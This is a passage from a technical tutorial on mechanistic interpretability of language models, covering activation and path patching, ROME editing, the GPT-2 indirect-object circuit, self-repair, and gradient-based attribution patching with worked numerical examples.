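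Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring a window of neighbouring MLP layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured the effect by probability, as in the original study, the joint effect peaked at 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. With other combinations of corruption and measure, the joint effect typically peaked at least 20 per cent above the sum.

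They suggest two reasons. First, when a researcher restores only one layer, its neighbours still receive corrupted input and keep writing corrupted output, whereas restoring a window of layers replaces all their outputs at once. Second, the layers may do something together that none of them can do separately, such as giving the right answer a large boost. Measuring the effect in probability can also widen the gap. Suppose the right answer starts at 5 per cent and each of three patches raises its logit by 1. Each patch alone adds 7.5 percentage points, for a sum of 22.5, but the three together add 46.4. The probability scale can't be the only cause, because the excess also appeared with logit difference.

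Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and patching windows of layers only if the single-layer effects are small. A result from a window applies to the window as a whole, so a researcher needs other evidence to credit any one layer in it.

### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues looked for further evidence by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the down-projection matrix W of one MLP block as a memory that returns a stored vector when it receives a matching key. The key k is the average of the block's neuron activations at the subject's last token over several short texts. The researcher searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then sets

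W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which activations are common in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories. Edits generalised best to reworded prompts when they targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took the match between this result and their traces as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

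That match was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at facts one by one. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, ROME should work better at a given layer for facts that trace strongly to that layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact they computed the share of the lost probability that tracing restored at each layer, using windows of five MLP layers and the best token position. They then edited the fact at nine different layers and scored each edit as

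rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Editing at layer 6 worked well even for many facts that traced most strongly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

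A ceiling effect probably accounts for part of this result. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left over 40 per cent unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most when the editing task copied the tracing set-up, with the model having to give the true answer despite a noised subject.

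Hase and colleagues think tracing finds where representations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas editing finds where changing the weights best alters the answer, so they don't conclude that the traces are wrong. The two locations can differ because each layer adds to a shared stream, and a strong enough edit at one layer may override what the model has accumulated over five or ten others. They summarise this explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", but don't test it. It is close to the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

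This defence keeps tracing credible, but it makes editing a weaker check on tracing results. If edits succeed at layers with no tracing effect, a successful edit at the traced layer doesn't confirm that the model stores the fact there. The experiments used models no larger than GPT-J and short English prompts about facts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later tested attention heads instead of layers. They started from an earlier study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 heads. That study used probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to pick the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random heads, it usually had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads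 were special.

They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edit they could find at each set of heads, training a small weight change to favour true answers over false ones. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. It often worked just as well at 16 random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective alone, and none of those five had scored well with the probes. If that fraction held throughout the model, about 200 heads could each control truthfulness, so success at one of them would not be evidence that truthfulness is located there.

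The result applies most directly to trained edits, because training can adjust an edit in many ways to produce the behaviour from wherever it is made. Activation patching is much less flexible, because no training adjusts the copied value to make the patch succeed. The result is still a good reason to include random units of the same size as controls, and to intervene on them as strongly as on the chosen units.

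### Looking for the responsible weights

Neither kind of experiment settles which weights are responsible for a behaviour. *Weight Patching*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), approaches this by swapping parameters instead of activations. It needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version of it that further training has made better at some task. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed, copies one unit's weights from the trained model into the base model, and measures how much of the difference between the two models disappears:

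effect of unit c = [F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

Sun and colleagues applied this to instructions such as writing only in English capitals, where no single next token shows whether the model is complying. They therefore defined F using the model's internal activations. They took the average difference between the trained model's stream vectors with and without the instruction, from the layer where adding this difference to the base model best restored the behaviour. F is the similarity between this average difference and the stream vector of the model under test. For comparison, they also copied activations from the trained model into the base model, using the same prompt and measure.

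In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations gave the highest scores to middle-layer heads and nearby neurons, while copying weights gave them mainly to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads from the activation test sharply reduced performance on the capitals task, but restoring them to the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the top early neurons from the weight test reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that early neurons produce the signal and middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on. They traced the top 20 heads back to the neurons that supply them and found that the weight test had also picked about 35 per cent of those neurons, averaged over the heads.

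On this reading, a residual-stream map would show a strong effect in the middle layers even though the weights that matter most are further down. The method locates only what the additional training changed, so it cannot find a capability that the base model already had. Sun and colleagues replaced all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four weight matrices, because some models share the other two between heads. This may have favoured neurons. Their neuron rankings also rely heavily on a gradient estimate. Its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact ranking by 80 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model but by only about half in the two larger ones.

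### A recent map: code that contradicts its own description

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used a residual-stream sweep to study what happens when a program's names or comments disagree with what it does. They wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In the first, the description and the code agree. The second changes the description, for instance from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, for instance from 0 to 1. When four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the output, their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on the conflicting versions, and many of their errors matched the misleading description.

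Abdelsalam and colleagues patched every layer at every token from the first changed token onwards, both from the matching version to the conflicting one and the reverse. They grouped the positions into three kinds. One kind, "carrier tokens", consists of tokens between the change and the end of the prompt where patching restored at least 0.3 of the difference.

| Position | Median share restored at the best layer | Typical best layer |
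|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens | 1.01 | 2 |
| Carrier tokens | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| Last token | 1.00 | 23–26 |

We learn little from the first and last rows, because the experiment's design would produce values near 1 at those two places in almost any model. The exact layers in those rows also mean little, because patching any of several neighbouring layers will restore about 1, and small fluctuations determine which is highest.

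The carrier tokens are the main finding. Half of the 720 sweeps had at most one carrier token, although the mean was 3.67. In one example, changing "even" to "odd" in the description had an effect first at the changed word, then at the 0 in the code's test for evenness, and finally at the end of the prompt. So by the middle layers, information from the description had reached the token in the code that it contradicted. When the models wrote unit tests instead of predicting outputs, the effect also passed through tokens they had already generated, mostly in layers 11 to 13.

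The map supports the claim that, for short functions with one or two small changes, the conflicting information passes through a few specific tokens in the middle layers of these models. The size of the effect there is less certain, because the cut-off excludes carriers that score below 0.3 and taking each token's best layer raises the figure further. The study also kept any pair whose two versions differed by at least 0.1 logits, so for the smallest differences a shift of 0.05 logits would count as restoring half. However, Abdelsalam and colleagues report a similar pattern with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, and they checked other minimum differences. It remains unclear whether the model resolves the conflict at the carrier tokens or only passes the information through them, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the heads, MLP blocks or paths involved.

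### Choosing what to refine, and when to stop

The layers to refine first are those where the map changes, which are often not the ones where its values are highest. In the Colosseum map, the value at "in" rises mainly between layers 12 and 20, while the value at "Colosseum" falls. Those eight layers contain 72 of the model's 234 components, and the researcher can start with the heads that write to "in". Including a layer or two on each side adds little work and helps in case the choice of prompt has shifted the boundary.

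A long stretch of high, steady values, such as the one at "Colosseum" up to layer 12, needs a different experiment, because the model may be doing a lot of computation there that the map doesn't show. Patching the MLP outputs at that position layer by layer, or holding them at their corrupted values as Meng and colleagues did, can show whether they matter. Mid-prompt positions with partial values are also worth examining, since the information may split between several routes. If two positions in the same layer each restore nearly everything, the model may hold two copies, and noising only one of them would then have little effect.

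No cut-off for "important" has a firm justification, so it makes sense to keep the sites that pass several different cut-offs. Cases like "Windows Media Player" are a reason to check individual maps before averaging them. The raw logit difference behind any large share is also worth checking.

The map alone is enough for some questions, such as by which layer the information has reached the last token, whether two models move it at a similar depth, or which position and layer to try first when training a probe. For choosing a layer to edit, the results of Hase and colleagues suggest that it is better to test edits directly at several layers than to refine the map. Abdelsalam and colleagues imagine programming tools that warn when a model is relying on a misleading comment, but they would first want reliable components or circuits. They treat residual-stream patching as a way to find where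 to look for them.

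## Refining to attention heads and the paths between them

A residual-stream map narrows the search to a few layers and positions. In the Colosseum example, these were layers 13 to 20 at the position of "in". Because the stream is a running sum, the researcher can patch the 16 attention and MLP outputs of these eight layers separately. If the attention outputs of three layers account for most of the effect, that leaves 24 heads to patch, eight per layer.

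Patching a head measures how much the answer depends on the head's output, but not how that output reaches the answer. One head may raise the logit of "Rome" directly, while another only changes what a later head attends to. Researchers use direct logit attribution and path patching to tell these cases apart.

### Direct logit attribution

To produce the logits, the model normalises the final stream vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector per token. Since the final stream vector is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too:

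logit(r) − logit(r′) = Σ_c (c · d) / σ

Here r and r′ are the right and wrong answers, and c runs over everything added to the stream at the last position. The vector d is the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, multiplied by the learned weights of the normalisation step, and σ is the size of the final stream vector. Each term is the direct contribution of one head, one MLP block or the embedding.

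For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions, with d = (1, −1) and σ = 1. A head that writes (3, 0) contributes 3, a head that writes (1, 2) contributes −1, and an MLP block that writes (2, 2) contributes 0 because it raises both answers equally. These contributions add up to a logit difference of 2.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with σ fixed at its normal value, a unit's direct contribution is the amount the logit difference would fall if that unit's output became zero and every other unit's output stayed the same. A single run of the model gives this figure for every head, so the method takes very little compute.

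But it misses any effect that passes through later units. A head at an earlier position has no direct route to the output, because another head has to carry its information to the last position. Even a head at the last position may affect the output entirely through later heads and MLP blocks. When McGrath and colleagues altered early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the output changed substantially, although those layers contributed almost nothing to it directly.

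### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace such indirect effects. It replaces what one unit (the sender) passes to one or more later units (the receivers), and leaves the sender's other effects alone. The receiver can be a particular input of an attention head or the final stream vector. Their version for attention heads works as follows:

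1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a second prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Freeze every other head at its original output, but let the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute. Store the input that each receiver now gets.
4. Run the original prompt once more, without changing the sender. Give the receivers the inputs stored in step 3, let everything after them recompute, and measure the change in logit difference.

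Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs remain open, so a "direct" effect in this version may include some of their processing.

The steps need two stored runs per prompt pair and two more for each sender. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as senders takes up to 290 runs per pair. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, which would take about an hour and a half at the ten runs per second assumed earlier.

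An invented example shows why this is useful. The logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In one model, head A contributes nothing directly, but its output causes head B to add 3. In another, head A adds 4 directly and causes head B to subtract 1.

| What the researcher takes from the corrupted run | A acts through B | A acts directly and B adjusts the result |
|---|---|---|
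| A's output, with everything after it recomputed | −3 | −3 |
| Only what A passes to the logits | 0 | −4 |
| Only what A passes to B | −3 | +1 |

Ordinary patching of A gives −3 in both models. Patching B alone would distinguish them, but it wouldn't show that B's output depends on A. In real models, the effects of separate paths needn't add up to the total effect, because later units combine their inputs nonlinearly.

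Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. They write it out so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, a researcher sets x₃ to the second prompt and leaves the other three copies unchanged. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small give about 16.8 million paths, even before the researcher separates heads and token positions. Researchers use automated methods such as edge attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) summarises, to estimate which connections matter most instead of testing every path individually.

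Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reverse the experiment. Where Wang and colleagues patch one path and look for a large change, they patch every path that a hypothesis calls unimportant and check that little changes. They score the hypothesis as

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched)

The score depends on the second prompt, as it does in ordinary patching. In one test, GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number, and the 40 can be replaced with any number up to 100. Adding noise to the number in the input to head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6) reduced the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent. Patching that head from a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0 per cent. The head may help the model recognise that there is a number without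 affecting which number comes next.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They built prompts from 15 templates and took the replacement activations from matching prompts with three unrelated names. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which re-examines the task with sparse-autoencoder features, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, probably because it uses a stricter definition of a correct answer.

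Wang and colleagues first patched the paths from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 reduced the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The first three heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual-stream vectors of various names by each head's weight matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. For these three heads, the name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

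Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the position it writes to with a key vector from each position it could read. It copies the value vector from a position it reads. They tested the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, since the choice between the names most likely depended on information at the last position. The paths from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. When they patched all four paths together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, John.

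The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that changed one signal or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the opposite one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The average error of this formula was 7 per cent of the normal logit difference.

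Since these heads don't attend to the first "John", another head must supply its position. Wang and colleagues traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to four heads that write at the second "John". Two of them, the duplicate-token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two attend to the next word, "went", as induction heads do. An induction head usually continues a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head attends to B when A appears again and raises B's logit. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already written at B's position that A came before it. Wang and colleagues found two previous-token heads by tracing the induction heads' keys at "went".

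| Class, roughly in order of discovery | Heads | Main attention | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last position to "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last position to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last position to second "John" | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
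| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to first "John" | Supplies the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Supplies the same position by another route |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Lets the induction heads find "went" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Contributes more when the name movers are gone |

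Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are weaker members of the classes that Wang and colleagues found by tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys. The circuit has 26 heads in all. Wang and colleagues describe this as 1.1 per cent of the model, but that figure counts each head separately at every token position. The circuit includes 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads.

The circuit contains no MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP block except the first without hurting performance much, but knocking out all the blocks after the first together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The heads therefore can't do the task alone, and the circuit mainly explains how information moves between positions.

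### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46 from its normal value of 3.56, or 13 per cent, so they put the circuit's faithfulness at 87 per cent. They compared average logit differences, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out can hide errors that cancel between prompts.

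For completeness, they removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should still perform alike:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. There are too many possible sets to test them all. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that built up sets one head at a time to maximise the score reached 3.09. This is also 87 per cent of the normal logit difference, but here a high number means a failure. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

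To test minimality, they looked, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. Every head passed, contributing at least 1 per cent of the normal logit difference, though some barely reached that threshold. For example, with all the name movers and negative heads removed, adding head 11.9 raised the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three weaker ones. Its logit difference was only 0.1 from the whole model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit despite having half as many heads. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. Testing only faithfulness would have given them good reason to prefer the less complete circuit.

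Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so in 0.4 per cent of prompts, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

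### Backup heads and self-repair

Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. They repeated the search for paths to the logits with those heads still knocked out and found other heads that contributed much more than before. They labelled the eight strongest that weren't already in another class "backup name movers".

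An ablation can therefore make an important head look almost useless. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues later found the same behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect, in their Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each one, they replaced the output of one layer with its output on other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after. Without compensation, an ablation should do at least as much damage as the loss of the layer's direct contribution, because it can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than that. In one example, ablating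 the attention output of layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of layer 20's attention output.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer with a direct contribution of 3 would lower the logit by only 0.9. The 70 per cent figure comes from ablating whole layers in one model, so it isn't an estimate for single heads. It also combines two processes: later attention layers contribute more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, lower it less. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

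The weaker suppression by MLP blocks raises the possibility that nothing switches on after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They don't delete a signal but vary its strength λ, where 1 is its value on the current prompt, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They claim that a later unit's contribution to the right answer then follows a straight line:

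E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The unit contributes −2 in the normal run and +1 when λ is 0. An ablation would make the unit appear to compensate for the loss, even though its response to the signal is the same throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they varied one or two neurons that together accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

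That is good evidence that some apparent repair is the release of existing opposition, but not yet that all of it is. Three of the ten heads didn't fit. In the larger models, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They dispute an earlier study by Rushing and Nanda, which concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

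Researchers can account for self-repair without knowing its cause. A head's direct contribution being much larger than the effect of ablating it suggests that other components are compensating. Knocking out similar heads together and then repeating the search can reveal the backups. Path patching to the logits freezes later heads, so they cannot compensate. To prevent MLP blocks from compensating, the researcher has to freeze them too.

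### Heads that lower the right answer

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and reduce its logit. Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of the heads' outputs reversed, and the original name was among the top five tokens 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. They speculate that such heads reduce the training loss when the model is confidently wrong.

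In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, as Ahmad and colleagues summarise it. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in backup behaviour, which makes sense because there is less to suppress when earlier heads stop predicting a name. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the negative heads became less negative, and head 10.7 even began to support the right name.

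Suppose the name movers contribute +4 to the logit difference and a negative head responds to their output by contributing −1.5, for a total of 2.5. Removing the name movers also removes the −1.5, so the logit difference falls by 2.5 rather than 4, even though no other head has taken over.

It is therefore safer to rank heads by the absolute size of their effects while keeping the sign, and to measure the logit difference, since probability can hide a harmful head. Opposing effects cancel, so the individual heads in an attention block with a small total effect may still be worth examining, especially if neighbouring blocks matter. Negative heads belong in the circuit, even if leaving them out brings the circuit's average output closer to the model's.

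### Heads with more than one role

In the indirect-object circuit, the induction heads carry information about the position of the first "John", although researchers had mainly known such heads for continuing repeated sequences. A name based on one task may therefore describe only part of what a head does. A head can also have opposing effects within a single task. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 improve performance through the S-inhibition heads' values but appear to reduce it through those heads' keys, and ordinary patching measures only the net effect.

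Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a head with two roles when they tested the standard account of induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They scored hypotheses on ordinary web text. A score of 0 per cent meant that a hypothesis did no better than treating the two induction heads as unimportant.

The standard account scored only 28.2 per cent. Including information that first-layer heads carry within a single position raised the score to 48.6 per cent, and allowing the heads to match up to three tokens of context raised it to 55.2 per cent. Many of the remaining errors were on tokens that had already occurred in the passage, such as "Newport", and induction didn't explain all of these cases. The researchers proposed that one of the induction heads, 1.5, also raises the logits of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever the surrounding text, which they called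 parroting.

To separate the heads' roles, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two narrower datasets. The unexplained effect was 24 per cent of the baseline on the dataset where induction was useful, and 54 per cent on the one where copying any earlier token was useful. Adding the paths needed for parroting brought the score on ordinary text to 73.5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that these heads may do other things too.

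Path patching can separate roles that use different inputs or receivers, and narrower prompts can help when the roles share both. Testing a head outside the original task also helps. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The two main duplicate-token heads again attended to earlier copies of the current token, but a weaker one, 0.10, didn't stand out. In ordinary text, 0.10 attends to the earlier copy mainly when the token is a name, which may explain the difference.

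### Training a model to use fewer connections

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (December 2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues tried to make the model itself easier to trace. They continued training GPT-2 small with a gate on every attention connection between two tokens. Training minimised the number of open gates while keeping loss on ordinary text close to its original level. The final model used 0.22 per cent of its attention connections. Its target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model.

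They then gave both models a string of letters that begins to repeat, and looked for the heads needed to continue it. They ranked heads by the effect of patching each one separately, kept the top ones and ablated the rest. On this single prompt, the sparse model needed 9 heads to reproduce 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter, and the original needed 61. On other tasks, including indirect object identification and tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections.

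The result suggests that a long list of heads in an ordinary model may reflect how training happened to distribute the computation, rather than how difficult the task is. GPT-2 can continue a repeated string with nine heads and predict ordinary text almost as well as before. This doesn't show that the original model uses only nine heads or that the other 52 are false positives. The ranking may still contain errors, since patching heads one at a time can underrate those with backups, and another selection method might reproduce the original's behaviour with fewer than 61.

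Researchers also cannot assume that the original model has the same circuit as the sparse one. On the indirect-object task and a task about comparing years, 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both models. Draye and colleagues give no chance level for this figure, but two random selections of 61 heads out of 144 would overlap by 42 per cent on average. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the additional training partly reorganised the computation as well as removing unused connections. The sparse circuit can suggest which heads to test in the original model, but researchers still have to patch them there.

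## Searching many units at once: gradient estimates and automated circuit discovery

Patching one unit at a time is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for small units in a large model with a long prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count about 2.7 billion units for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Even at ten runs a second, much faster than a model of that size would run, patching them all on one prompt pair would take about eight and a half years. Researchers therefore either estimate the effects from gradients or train a search that tests many units together.

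### Attribution patching

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when that activation changes slightly. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses it to predict the effect of a patch without running the patch. For denoising, the prediction is

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the activation, m is the metric, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. For noising, the researcher takes the gradient from the clean run and reverses the subtraction. One backward pass produces the gradients for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every effect on a prompt pair. For all heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda calculates a speed-up of about 30,000 times.

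The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate throughout the patch, which is more plausible when the patch is small. Nanda found it decent for head outputs and bad for whole residual-stream vectors, partly because normalisation divides the stream vector by its size. In an invented two-dimensional example, the metric is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length. The corrupted vector is (−3, 4) and the clean one is (3, 4), so both have length 5.

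| Patch | Real effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, from (−3, 4) to (3, 4) | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| One head's share, from (−3, 4) to (−2.4, 4) | 0.086 | 0.077 |

The estimate is 36 per cent too low for the whole vector but only 10 per cent too low for the head.

Attribution estimates also add up exactly within a layer, so the estimate for an attention block is the sum of the estimates for its heads. This is convenient when moving from blocks to heads, but real effects may not add up, for instance when two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other.

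### Thresholds and integrated gradients

A single gradient can miss an effect completely if the activation crosses a threshold between the two runs. Suppose the metric is ReLU(a − 1), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching in the clean value raises the metric from 0 to 2. But at a = 0 the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0. Starting from the clean run overestimates the effect, because the gradient there is 1 and the estimated drop is 3, while the real drop is 2.

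Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the line between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. The researcher can only sample some points on the line, so the computed estimate can be slightly off. With five equally spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), four are past the threshold and the estimate is 2.4. With 50 points it is 2.04.

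Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. EAP-IG also averages the gradient over several steps, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of it. The first mixes the embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and runs the model on each mixture. The second mixes the activations layer by layer, which multiplies the number of evaluations by the number of layers. With five steps in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, it needs 130 evaluations instead of five. The first version changes every activation in the model at once, so, unlike the averaging in the ReLU example, it is not guaranteed to recover the effect of one patch exactly.

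### Two causes of missed units

Kramár and colleagues looked for units that have a large effect when patched but a small gradient estimate, and found two common causes. The first is attention concentrated almost entirely on one position. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a score 10 higher than the second. Softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, gives the first position a weight of 0.99995. If patching a key makes the first score 10 lower than the second, that weight falls to 0.00005. But softmax is so flat at the starting point that the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009.

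Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of the changed weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two more forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the metric directly and takes away 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. One of the worst misses Kramár and colleagues found was a neuron whose direct effect was about 12 times its total effect.

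To reduce this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, estimate every effect again, and average the absolute values of the results. Suppose the neuron above is in one layer of a 12-layer model and the cancelling route passes through another. The neuron's estimated effect is 0 when its own layer is blocked, 5 when the cancelling layer is blocked, and 0.05 when any of the other ten is blocked. They divide the total by one less than the number of layers, which gives 5.5 / 11 = 0.5. The result matches the real effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the neuron is no longer near the bottom of the list. The method requires one extra backward pass per layer. It helps less when effects are averaged over many prompt pairs, since the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

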